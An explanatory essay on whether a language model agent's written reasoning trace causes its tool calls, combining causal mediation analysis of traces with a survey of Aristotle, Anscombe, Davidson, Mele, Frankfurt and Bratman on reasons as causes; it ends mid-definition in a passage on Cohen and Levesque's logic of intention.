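# What causes an AI agent's actions: its written reasoning, or its beliefs, desires and intentions

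## How a language model agent comes to act, and what counts as the cause

A language model agent combines a large language model with software that can act on the model's output, such as by searching the web, editing a file, sending a message or paying a bill. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. This text often reads like a person making up their mind, and it comes right before the action, so readers easily take it for the cause. Philosophers since Aristotle have offered a different kind of explanation, in which an agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. How well either explanation fits a language model is largely an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing how such a system gets from a request to an action.

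### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call is structured model output that surrounding software executes. OpenAI documents each part of one for gpt-oss, a family of open models, using an example in which the user asks, "What is the weather like in SF?"

Before the model acts, the application assembles one long text containing general settings (including how much the model should reason), the developer's instructions, the user's question and descriptions of the available tools. One description gives a function's name, get_current_weather, and briefly states its purpose and inputs. The function itself is in the application's code. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for the company's commercial models, likewise describes putting tool definitions into the model's input, in a syntax the model was trained on.

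A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, for each token at each layer of the network. It uses these to score every token that might come next. A separate rule picks either the highest-scoring token or one drawn at random, weighted by the scores. The software adds that token to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) splits this cycle into seven stores, from the raw input to the text on the screen, so that a researcher can interfere with each one separately.

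In OpenAI's example, the model first generates the trace, "Need to use function get_current_weather." Each token joins the sequence and becomes input for the next. Boman corrects the usual picture of a scratchpad by pointing out that later steps draw on the tokens, while the characters a person sees are only a rendering of them. The model then opens a new message, with the function's name as the recipient in the header and San Francisco as the location in the body. A special token marks the end of the call, and the software stops generating when it reaches that token.

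Nothing happens outside the model until the application reads the name and the location and runs its own weather code. The application then appends the result, sunny and 20 degrees, to the sequence, where it also keeps the earlier reasoning. The model runs again and writes its answer. A more cautious developer could have written code that refused the call or asked a person first.

Users of commercial models rarely see the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to reasoning in Claude models, no setting returns it. A different model writes a summary, and the newest models return the summary only if the developer asks for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. Both companies have developers pass the full reasoning back, encrypted where necessary, so that the model can continue from it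 after a tool call.

The Claude model that makes the call never receives the summary, so the summary cannot have caused the call, however well it fits. The summary is indirect evidence about the trace. Some recent Claude models also write a progress note immediately before a tool call, and Anthropic describes the note as meant for the person watching rather than as reasoning. Text can therefore appear right before an action without being meant to produce it.

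### Proximate causes, remote causes and justifications

The proximate cause of an action is the last link in the causal chain before it, and remote causes are earlier links. The remote causes of the weather call include the training that made the model tend to answer such questions with tools, the developer's decision to offer this tool, and the user's question.

The last link in the causal chain depends on what counts as the action. If the action is the weather lookup, the last link is the application's code. If the action is the model's output of the tool call, the last link is the computation that scored the possible next tokens, together with the random draw that picked one, and the trace comes one step earlier. The second definition is more useful here because ordinary software handles everything after the call. Aristotle used the term "last cause" to answer the same question about people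 and animals. People who call the trace the proximate cause usually mean, more loosely, that it was the last point at which the action was still undecided.

A justification is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it caused the action. "Today's weather cannot be in the training data, so a lookup is needed" justifies the call, even if the model would have called the function after any sentence containing the word "weather". A cause may also justify nothing. For example, the call might have depended on the function's place in the list of tools. A model that has learned from human writing can produce a fitting justification in either case, so the quality of its reasoning is weak evidence about whether that reasoning caused the action.

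### The interventionist test

When a trace mentions the weather function, a weather call will nearly always follow. This could be because the trace causes the call, but the same pattern would appear if something in the user's question produced both, without either influencing the other. To tell which is true, a researcher has to intervene. On the interventionist account of causation, whose best-known version is the philosopher James Woodward's, X is a cause of Y if changing X while holding everything else fixed changes Y.

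To apply the test to a trace, a researcher stops the model after it has written its reasoning, replaces the reasoning, lets the model continue, and counts how often it still makes the same call. This takes repeated runs because tokens are drawn at random. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for instance, inserts hints into traces and draws 100 outputs for each query, model and condition.

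The choice of replacement also matters. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with four versions of the trace: the model's own, a correct one from an outside source, one with a minimal error, and an irrelevant one of the same length. The irrelevant version is there to check whether any extra tokens would have had the same effect. He calls a system sensitive at a given stage when an intervention there changes its average error rate. He cautions that this does not make the stage the "unique root cause" of an error, because the parts interact and any change upstream alters everything downstream. His paper reports no results from these tests.

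The phrase "holding the rest fixed" is also ambiguous, because changing one thing can change others downstream. A researcher who changes the user's question can keep the original trace or have the model write a new one. Both are legitimate experiments, but they measure different things.

### Two routes from prompt to action

The prompt (everything that the application put into the model) affects the tool call in two ways. It shapes the trace, which in turn shapes the call, and it also affects the call directly, because the model draws on the tokens of both the prompt and the trace when it computes the call. When developers force a tool call, which some Claude models still allow, the response opens with the call and contains no trace.

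The trace-mediated effect is the part of an input's effect on the action that passes through the words of the written reasoning. The direct effect is the rest. Each position in the sequence draws on everything before it, so a change in the prompt also changes the activations at the trace's tokens, even if every word of the trace stays the same. Swapping texts counts that influence as direct. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) instead replaces the activations at the trace's tokens and compares the damage with that from matched control replacements. Because the two methods measure different things, they can give different results for the same trace and both be correct.

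The arrow from trace to call exists only if the trace comes first. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, write out both orders for models that drive cars or control robots. In the usual order, the probability of a given piece of reasoning and a given decision is

P(reasoning | input) × P(decision | reasoning, input).

With the order reversed, it is

P(decision | input) × P(reasoning | decision, input).

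Reasoning that a model writes after a decision can't affect that decision and can only explain it afterward. But when an agent works in many steps, a comment it writes after one tool call is part of the input to the next, so the comment can affect the next call.

### A worked example

Prompt A is the earlier question, "What is the weather like in SF?", and prompt B asks what the weather there is usually like in October. Trace A reads "Need to use function get_current_weather." Trace B reads "This is about typical conditions, so no tool is needed." A researcher pairs each prompt with each trace and measures the probability that the agent then calls the weather function. The numbers are invented.

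| Probability of the call | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Switching from prompt A with its own trace to prompt B with its own trace lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, a total effect of 0.85. How much of that effect went through the trace?

Changing the prompt but keeping trace A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, a direct effect of 0.10. Changing the trace as well lowers it from 0.80 to 0.05, an effect of 0.75 through the trace.

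If we instead change the trace first, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, so the effect through the trace is 0.60. Changing the prompt then lowers it from 0.30 to 0.05, a direct effect of 0.25.

Both calculations are correct and add up to 0.85. The trace accounts for nearly nine tenths of the effect in the first and about seven tenths in the second.

The gap arises because the effects of the prompt and the trace overlap. Compared with the bottom right of the table, where the call is rare, prompt A alone raises the call's probability by 0.25 and trace A alone raises it by 0.75. Together they raise it by 0.85 rather than 1.00, because each does some of what the other would have done. The two calculations differ only in whether they deduct the missing 0.15 from the prompt's share or from the trace's. Statisticians have long known about this. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural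 Effect Models* (2019) notes that such a split "is not unique" when the two routes interact, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that the indirect effect can be defined with the treatment at either of its values.

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the standard definitions. Under his rule, the total effect of a change is its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For the change from B to A, the indirect effect is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The direct effect of changing back to B, with trace A kept in place, is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The total effect is therefore 0.75 − (−0.10) = 0.85, which matches the direct calculation, 0.90 − 0.05.

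One has to watch for this when reading experiments. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add a hint to a question and ask how much of its effect on the answer passes through the trace. They measure both effects from the same baseline, the question without the hint:

direct effect = P(hinted prompt, original trace) − P(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = P(original prompt, hinted trace) − P(original prompt, original trace)

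If A were the hinted version, the table would give 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to more than the total effect. Both figures are correct, but they are not shares of that effect.

Language models have one large advantage over the usual subjects of causal mediation analysis, because researchers can run the mixed condition by pasting trace B under prompt A. In medicine, nobody can give a patient a drug while keeping the patient's blood pressure at exactly the level it would have had without the drug. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) calls the mixed condition a product of the imagination. The pairing may still be odd, since the trace is about typical conditions and the question is about the weather now. Some of the 0.30 may reflect how the model handles this mismatch.

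Now suppose the call is certain in three cells of the table and impossible only when both prompt and trace are B. A researcher starts with prompt A and trace A, changes the trace to B, sees no change in the call, and concludes that the trace had no influence. Under prompt B, the same edit would have taken the call from certain to impossible. A null result from editing a trace is therefore weak evidence that the trace cannot affect the action, because the prompt alone may have been enough to produce it.

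The question of what caused the call therefore has a definite answer only after someone specifies which prompt is held fixed and which text the trace is compared with. Compared with trace B, the trace made a difference of 0.60 given prompt A and 0.75 given prompt B. Someone who quotes a single figure for the trace's contribution may not have noticed that it depends on these choices.

### Four questions

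"Did the reasoning cause the action?" runs together four questions.

1. Influence: would a different trace have led to a different action, or made one more likely?
2. Completeness: does everything that influenced the action appear in the trace?
3. Truth of the stated reasons: are the reasons in the trace the ones that worked?
4. Reality of beliefs, desires and intentions: do these words describe anything in the model that does causal work?

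Showing that a reasoning trace influenced an action seldom settles whether the reason it states is the true one. Suppose an agent writes "The user may be travelling, so current conditions matter" before calling a weather tool, and deleting that sentence makes the call less likely. The trace then influenced the call. But if a researcher changes "travelling" to "gardening" and the probability of the call stays the same, the stated reason is false, because the influence came from some other feature of the sentence, perhaps the words "current conditions".

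A trace can be incomplete even if everything in it is accurate. The remark about travel might pass every such test even though the call also depended on a line in the developer's instructions that the trace never mentions. Zaman and Srivastava use this distinction to criticize a common kind of experiment, which classes a trace as unfaithful (not correctly reporting what influenced the output) if it omits a planted hint that changed the answer. They argue that a trace has to leave things out because it condenses a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences, so an omission does not by itself show that the rest is false. That seems right, but omissions still matter to a person who reads traces to oversee an agent. If the trace omits the factor that changed the answer, the reader will be wrong about what would have prevented that answer.

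Whether a model has beliefs, desires and intentions is a separate question from whether its written reasoning affects its actions. A sentence such as "I want to give an accurate answer" could change what the model does next even if no state in the model works like a desire. Or the model could have a state that works like a belief, and its written reasoning could describe that state incorrectly. Distinguishing these possibilities takes evidence from inside the model, or from the pattern of its choices over many situations, because rewriting sentences in the reasoning will not distinguish them.

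### The basic research tools

Most research on a model's internals studies its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from these activations, such as which tool the model is about to call. A probe can succeed even when the model never uses the information. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) notes that probes show where information is present but "do not prove causality".

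Steering goes further because it is a full intervention. Researchers add a chosen vector (a list of numbers representing a direction in activation space) to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. However, the vector may change more than the researchers intended.

In resampling, a researcher has the model rewrite the text of its reasoning many times from a chosen point and sees how often the outcome changes. If the same action follows nearly every time, the reasoning after that point makes little difference. A related measure looks in the reasoning for the commitment point, after which the model would choose the same action whenever it was forced to choose immediately. A model can commit internally at a different point than it does in its output, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in activations instead of words, measures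 the two separately.

Probes and steering need access to a model's activations, so in practice researchers can use them only on open models or while working at the company that trained the model. Editing traces is nearly as restricted. Anthropic requires developers to return the latest reasoning unaltered, and on several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the system checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed and can reject the request if so. Such a check rules out pasting one prompt's trace under another prompt, the step that fills the off-diagonal cells of the table. Outside researchers therefore run these experiments mostly on open models, and applying their results to commercial agents requires a further assumption.

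## Aristotle, Anscombe and Davidson on what causes an action

Aristotle's phrase "last cause" comes from *De Motu Animalium* (On the Motion of Animals), a short treatise on how living things move themselves. In the seventh chapter, he asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't, which shows that thought alone can't set the body moving. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both drew on his answer in the mid-twentieth century, but they disagreed about whether reasons are causes.

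### Two premises and an action

In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle compares acting with drawing a conclusion. Someone who grasps both premises of a proof grasps the conclusion at once. When the premises concern what to do, he claims, they result in an action. A man who thinks that every man ought to walk, and that he is a man, immediately walks. If he thinks that no man should walk now, he stays where he is, which Aristotle also counts as a result. In both cases, Aristotle adds, this happens only if nothing compels or prevents him.

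The coat example has more steps. A man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. To make it, he first needs something else, which requires something else in turn. He reasons back until he reaches a thing he can get now, and starts by getting it.

The shortest example is a drink. Appetite supplies "I want to drink", the senses supply "this is drink", and the animal drinks.

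Each example combines a premise of the good with a premise of the possible. The first concerns something the agent wants or thinks worth doing, and the second concerns something within reach that would satisfy it. People often skip an obvious premise. For example, someone who thinks walking is good for man does not pause over "I am a man". Aristotle concludes that we act quickly when we act without reflection, because an active desire takes the place of inquiry. He writes that desire is "the last or immediate cause of movement", and that it arises after perception, imagination or thought.

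In *De Anima* (On the Soul), Aristotle fits these events into a scheme from his physics, which requires a mover that does not itself move, an instrument that moves something else while in motion, and a thing moved. *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (Klaus Corcilius, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) explains how the scheme applies to animals. The unmoved mover is the object of desire as the animal perceives, imagines or thinks of it, so water the animal has not noticed does not move it. Desire is the instrument, because perception sets it in motion and it then moves the body. The thing moved is the animal. Aristotle needed an unmoved mover because he held that the soul has no extension and can't be in motion. His predecessors did not need one, since they held that the soul moves first and passes its motion on.

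Desire also has a bodily side. A pleasant object heats the region around the heart and a painful one chills it. The heat or cold expands or contracts a gas that Aristotle calls connate pneuma, which moves the tendons and joints. Although these physical steps come between the desire and the movement of a leg, Aristotle calls desire the last cause, presumably because it is the last step that depends on how things look to the animal. He compares the steps that follow desire to the workings of automatic puppets.

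Perception can also move part of a body without any desire. In the treatise's final chapter, Aristotle says that a person's heart can start pounding at a thought, without the person wanting it to. He calls this movement involuntary. The animal as a whole does not move itself when its heart pounds in this way.

### What the syllogism is for

Later philosophers called this pattern the practical syllogism, a name Aristotle never used. They usually read it as a description of deliberation, in which the premises are thoughts a person goes through before acting. Corcilius rejects that reading for *De Motu Animalium*. He reads the syllogism as an analogy: a desire and the perception of something that would satisfy it together produce movement as reliably as two premises produce a conclusion. On his reading, the premises illustrate how the triggering cause works and do not state the agent's reasons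 for acting.

Much in the treatise supports this reading. Aristotle is looking for a cause common to all animals that move themselves, including insects, which do not deliberate. The drink example applies to a dog as well as to a person. The coat example is harder to fit in, because the man plainly reasons about means. Corcilius replies that this reasoning only brings the man to see something he can do here and now, and the usual mechanism then produces the action. That seems a fair account of this chapter, though it means Aristotle needs a separate account of deliberation. Corcilius cites Martha Nussbaum's 1978 commentary as taking a different view, and John Cooper published another interpretation in 2020.

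Scholars also disagree about whether the syllogism concludes in a judgment or an action. Casanova (2014), in *De Motu Animalium and Practical Syllogism Revisited*, argues that it concludes in a judgment and that the treatise gives no support to the other view, which he attributes to Anscombe, Nussbaum and Alejandro Vigo. The wording of chapter 7 counts against him, because Aristotle says explicitly that the conclusion is an action and repeats this about the coat. Yet the conclusion in the coat example, "I must make a coat", looks like a judgment, and the earlier step "I need a coat" certainly is one.

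In his ethical works, Aristotle says that deliberation ends in a desire, which he calls choice. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, argues that a person chooses an act, such as walking, for the sake of a goal, such as health, and does not choose that some proposition be true. A choice can be correct or incorrect but, unlike a belief, it cannot be true or false. If Price is right, deliberation can end in something that is more practical than a belief but is not yet an action.

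### Reciting the premises

People often state good premises and then act against them. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how someone can know that an act is bad and do it anyway, which philosophers now call weakness of will.

Part of Aristotle's answer is that a person can have knowledge without using it. A man may know that dry food is good for all human beings, that he is human, and that food of a certain kind is dry. If he doesn't notice that the food in front of him is of that kind, or isn't thinking of it, it isn't strange for him to act against the rest of what he knows.

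Aristotle also describes people who have knowledge in an even weaker sense, such as those who are asleep, mad or drunk. Anger and sexual desire also alter the body and put a person in a similar condition. Such a person may still say the right things, but Aristotle thinks this proves nothing, because a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles, an earlier Greek philosopher. Beginners can likewise string together the phrases of a subject they don't yet know, since knowledge takes time to become part of a person. Aristotle concludes that people who lack self-control speak like actors on a stage.

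He then describes the conflict. A man who believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this thing is sweet, must taste it if nothing prevents him. Another man has a general belief that forbids tasting, but he also believes that everything sweet is pleasant. He sees that this thing is sweet, and he has an appetite for sweet things. The first belief implies that he should avoid it, but the appetite can move his limbs, and he eats. Aristotle adds that the last premise, the one about this particular thing, determines what people do. The weak-willed man either lacks that premise while the appetite lasts or has it only in the way a drunk has the verses he recites.

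So a person can say both premises without being moved by them. Aristotle denies that the words show the speaker has the knowledge, but not that saying them can have effects. A beginner who repeats the phrases of a subject may well be on the way to learning it.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that a reason was the wrong sort of thing to be a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even the statement "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" makes sense of Gilbert's kneeling without naming his decision as its cause.

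Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) is the most important work in this tradition. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to ask for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes her best-known example, in which a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he answers that he is operating a pump. Further questions reveal that he is pumping water, that the water is poisoned, and that he is poisoning the people in the house because he wants them dead for the sake of world peace. His answers give the order of means and ends and the descriptions under which his action is intentional. If he had replied "I was not aware I was doing that" when asked why he was pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally.

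Anscombe accepted that mental events can cause behaviour. In *Agents, Actions and Reasons*, Maria Alvarez reports two of Anscombe's examples of such mental causes: martial music excites someone into marching up and down, and a face at the window makes someone jump. But someone who jumps to reach a book has a reason for jumping, and Anscombe thought it was a mistake to treat that reason as another cause of the same sort.

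Anscombe replaced it with practical knowledge, the knowledge agents have of what they are doing without observing themselves. She took from Thomas Aquinas the idea that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". It is at least a formal cause, Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. When a man pumps water, his knowledge of what he is doing makes his arm movements a case of pumping water and sets the standard they have to meet. If the movements fall short of that standard, the mistake is in the performance, not in the knowledge. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also thought that this knowledge produces the movements.

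Anscombe's test with the pump shows at most that an agent must have some awareness of an intentional action, because "I was not aware of that" normally expresses a complete lack of awareness. This is weaker than requiring the agent to know what they are doing. Her account also doesn't identify which reason a person acted on. Asking "Why?" uncovers reasons the agent recognises, but a person may recognise two good reasons for doing something and have acted on only one of them.

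### Davidson's challenge

Davidson used that gap to argue against the consensus. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson 2001), he first explains when a reason makes sense of an action. The agent must have a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, toward actions of a certain kind, and must believe that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls the pair a primary reason.

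The belief has to concern the action under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light was his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler.

Davidson's opponents could accept nearly all of this, since it only shows that the agent saw something in favour of the action. But Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action. His argument is that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.

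The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus's. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make his visit intelligible. But suppose he went for the haircut and not the soda. Davidson says this is true because the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go, and the desire for soda did not. The fit between the desire for a haircut and the visit can't be what makes it true, because the desire for soda fits equally well. Philosophers now use the name "Davidson's Challenge" for the demand that anyone who rejects this answer supply another.

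Davidson's main support for this causal view, which he associated with Aristotle, was that no rival view seemed able to explain how reasons and actions are connected. A workable alternative would therefore weaken the argument.

Agents can therefore also be wrong about why they acted. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and who wants both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be wrong about which one caused the act. Davidson still thought people normally know their own reasons without needing evidence, and he presented such errors as rare.

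Aristotle likened the weak-willed man to a drunk, but Davidson held in a later essay on weakness of will (1969) that a person can intentionally take one course while judging that another would be better, all things considered. The reason that most strongly influences an action need not be the one the agent thinks best. We therefore can't infer what moved people from how they rank their reasons, even when the ranking is sincere.

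### Melden's objection

A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that reasons could not cause actions because the two are logically connected. A driver who raises his arm is intentionally signalling a turn only if he means to signal. On the view that philosophers take from David Hume, a cause and its effect are separate things, and either could exist without the other. If signalling requires the intention to signal, the intention can't be a separate cause of it.

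Davidson answered that Melden had confused events with descriptions of events. Calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, but the heat and the injury are still two separate things. The wording of a causal statement can make it trivial without changing whether one event caused the other. For example, "the cause of B caused B" is true by its wording alone, yet the cause did bring about B.

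The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates the same distinction. "Jack's walking in the room" and "Jack's stomping in the room" may name one event, which woke Jill. Both phrases refer to the cause, but only "stomping" explains why she woke.

Davidson pointed out that Melden's explanation was incomplete. Melden could say that, for a driver approaching a turn, raising an arm counts as signalling. This identifies the gesture but doesn't explain why the driver made it, because he might have had a reason to signal and raised his arm for some other reason. Melden also demanded a mental event that could be the cause, and Davidson suggested an ordinary one, the driver noticing his turn coming up.

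Other critics argued that causes require laws. Rocks break windows in a regular way, they said, but threatened people don't all respond alike. Davidson replied that we are often sure of a cause without having a law to predict from. He was sure the rock broke the window because he saw it happen, though he couldn't have said which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover the case, but it need not describe the events as we do. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but we wouldn't look for a law relating events reported on those pages. The laws that cover actions might likewise describe them in neurological, chemical or physical terms.

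That reply created a difficulty, which Alvarez sets out as a dilemma. If physical events in the brain and nerves cause the movement, it is unclear what the desire contributes. If the desire is something over and above the brain event, every action has two causes, each enough by itself. If the desire is the brain event, the physical explanation is already complete, so explaining the movement by what the person wanted looks superfluous. Davidson denied that this was a problem, but many philosophers since have thought that it is one. The barber example does not help them, because it shows only that one of Larry's desires made the difference, not that it did so by being a desire for a haircut.

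Some philosophers accept Davidson's argument that reason explanations are causal but reject his view that reasons are mental states. Alvarez's *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013) separates these two claims. If someone waters the plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, their reason is that fact about water. They must know the fact for it to be their reason, but their knowing it is not the reason.

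### Explaining actions by their goals

Teleologists, who explain actions by the goals they serve, took up Davidson's challenge. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon (2016) describe Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. Either fact could have been her reason, but she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, and she would not have eaten it if it had not been healthy. So health was her reason. According to the teleologists, these statements are true because of the goal-directed structure of her action, not because of any causal relation between mental states and bodily movements.

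This works well for telling Mary's two reasons apart. It is less obvious that this approach avoids causation, because the teleologists establish something about the healthiness of the asparagus that is very close to what the interventionist test requires of a cause. The remaining dispute is about what makes the "would have" statements true, which the example can't settle.

The method also runs into trouble when the agent has a backup reason. Suppose Larry went for the haircut, but would have gone for the soda had he not wanted a haircut. Removing his desire for a haircut would not change whether he goes, so the simple test wrongly implies that it was not his reason. A teleologist can look at his behaviour more closely. If Gus had moved the barber's chair to a back room, Larry would have walked past the fridge to reach it. Davidson can describe the case more briefly by saying that the desire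 for soda was present but did not cause Larry to go, though he too would need evidence of this kind to find out which desire was the cause.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson argued that a person acts on a reason only if the reason causes the action, but he recognized that this is not enough. In a 1973 essay, he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally.

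Yet the case meets every condition of the simple causal theory, because the climber has a desire and a belief that would make sense of letting go, and they cause his hand to open. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Aristotle could exclude the pounding heart because there was no desire for the movement. It is less clear what he could say about the climber, who does have the desire.

The causal chain can also become deviant after the agent has acted. In the same essay, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally and wanted the death that his shot caused, but hardly anyone would call the killing intentional.

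Alfred Mele repairs the theory by adding an intention between the reasons and the movement. Michael Bratman had already argued that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. Mele requires that forming the intention be the proximate cause of the action. The climber forms no intention to let go, so his letting go does not count as an action. The requirement also excludes a harder case, in which the climber decides to let go in a minute and the decision so horrifies him that his hand opens now. He has formed the intention, but the proximate cause of his hand opening is the horror.

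The difficulty lies in the word "proximate". Signals travel through nerves and muscles between any intention and any movement, much as heat and pneuma did in Aristotle's account. If all of those count as links, no intention is ever a proximate cause and nobody acts intentionally. If the ordinary signals don't count but the horror does, we need a principle that separates them. The obvious one is that ordinary signals carry out the intention and horror does not, but carrying out an intention is very nearly what the theory set out to explain. Mele's requirement also covers only the last stretch of the chain. Panic at his own wish might have left the climber with a sudden intention to let go, and the requirement would be met however the intention arose. (It also assumes that intentions have effects, which some people doubted after Benjamin Libet's experiments on the brain.)

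For the case of the stampeding pigs, Mele and his co-author Moser add the condition that the outcome must roughly follow the agent's plan. The killer's plan didn't include a stampede, so the condition correctly implies that he didn't kill intentionally. But the condition depends heavily on how "roughly" is understood, because a man who aims at the heart and kills by hitting the head has also departed from his plan, yet he has killed intentionally.

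Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look for the right earlier cause. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* quotes him as saying that the question is whether the movements "as they occur are under the person's guidance". Other philosophers have explained this guidance as sensitivity to circumstances. A man letting go of a rope on purpose would have opened his hand differently if the rope had been stickier, and would have changed what he was doing if he had realised that a latch fastened the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would have slackened in the same way in either case.

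Guidance explains the climber case more convincingly than proximity does, because the problem there is that nothing was steering the hand. It also handles an example in which an intention to let go directly sets off a spasm. The intention meets Mele's proximity requirement, but the spasm is still not an action.

Frankfurt's guidance account also has limits. A body steers many of its processes without the person doing anything. Sweating, for example, keeps the temperature steady and responds to changes in the weather, but nobody sweats intentionally. Frankfurt therefore has to say that the person does the guiding, and it is hard to explain what that means without bringing back the idea of acting intentionally. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to define intentional action in simpler terms, but less so for Davidson, who had come to think that nobody could analyse the freedom to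 act without using the notion of intention. Some movements, such as flicking a switch, may also be over before any correction is possible, so guidance has to include a mere readiness to correct. Nor does guidance settle the case of the pigs. The killer guides his finger on the trigger, but he can't control the bullet after he fires, whether it hits or misses, so the condition about his plan is still needed.

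Guidance by itself does not answer Davidson's challenge either, because Larry steers himself to the barber's whichever desire he is acting on. Kieran Setiya's stronger version requires that the desire causing the behaviour also continue to guide it toward its object. Following the chair to the back room would then show that Larry was acting on a desire for a haircut, and stopping at the fridge would show that he was acting on a desire for soda.

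More recent proposals draw the missing condition from psychology, for example from the agent's attention or the fine-grained intentions that control movement. None has won general agreement. Di Nucci would stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the idea that control is what makes something an action. But changing theories may not remove the difficulty, since some philosophers have argued that the causal theory's rivals face parallel problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

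## Intentions and belief-desire-intention programs

People often want something, know how to get it, and do nothing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants clean teeth and believes they must visit the dentist to get them, but doesn't set off until they intend to go. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions settle what a person will do and control what the person then does, while desires do neither. If he is right, Davidson's primary reason is not enough to start an action. Davidson later agreed that intentions are more than beliefs and desires.

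Computer scientists took up the idea in the late 1980s for practical reasons. Their programs are useful here because a programmer can find the item labelled "intention", change it and see how the program then behaves.

### What an intention does

An intention settles what to do, so someone who has decided to play basketball this afternoon can stop weighing the game against other ways to spend the time. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires make equally attractive. The intention then explains why the person later acts on that option rather than another, which their beliefs and desires don't explain.

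An intention also resists reconsideration. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman holds that people need a special reason to give up a plan once they have adopted it. Plans usually start out sketchy, and people fill in the details when the time comes. Someone who has decided to see the dentist on Tuesday still has to work out how to get there.

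Intentions rule out incompatible options too. A person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent when they fit into one overall plan that the person could carry out if all their beliefs were true. He requires this of intentions but not of desires because people use plans to coordinate their activities over time and with each other, and a plan that is impossible to carry out as a whole is no use for that.

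Bratman also separated intending to do something from doing it intentionally. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, guiding one missile with each hand toward its own target. The player knows that hitting both targets is impossible, because the machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit. But each shot is difficult, and trying both improves the chance of hitting one. The player hits target 1 through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If the player also intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player intended to hit target 2 as well. It would be irrational to hold two intentions while knowing they were incompatible, yet the player's strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that acting intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily the thing one does. A complete list of someone's intentions could therefore leave out some of what they do intentionally.

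Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, denies that intentions are a separate kind of state. He defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, and claims that this view can explain the features Bratman relied on. Bratman's 1984 paper argued against this view only indirectly, by setting out a theory with separate intentions and treating its plausibility as evidence against the reduction. Program designers could give intentions their own place in memory without settling whether intentions are a separate kind of state in people.

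### Intention as a persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's theory into logic in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specify how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when it can drop that goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their central definition, that of a persistent goal:

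P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, ALWAYS ¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )

In words, agent x has chosen that p will be true later and believes that p is not true yet. It will not give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be true.

An intention to perform an action a is a persistent goal with a particular content:

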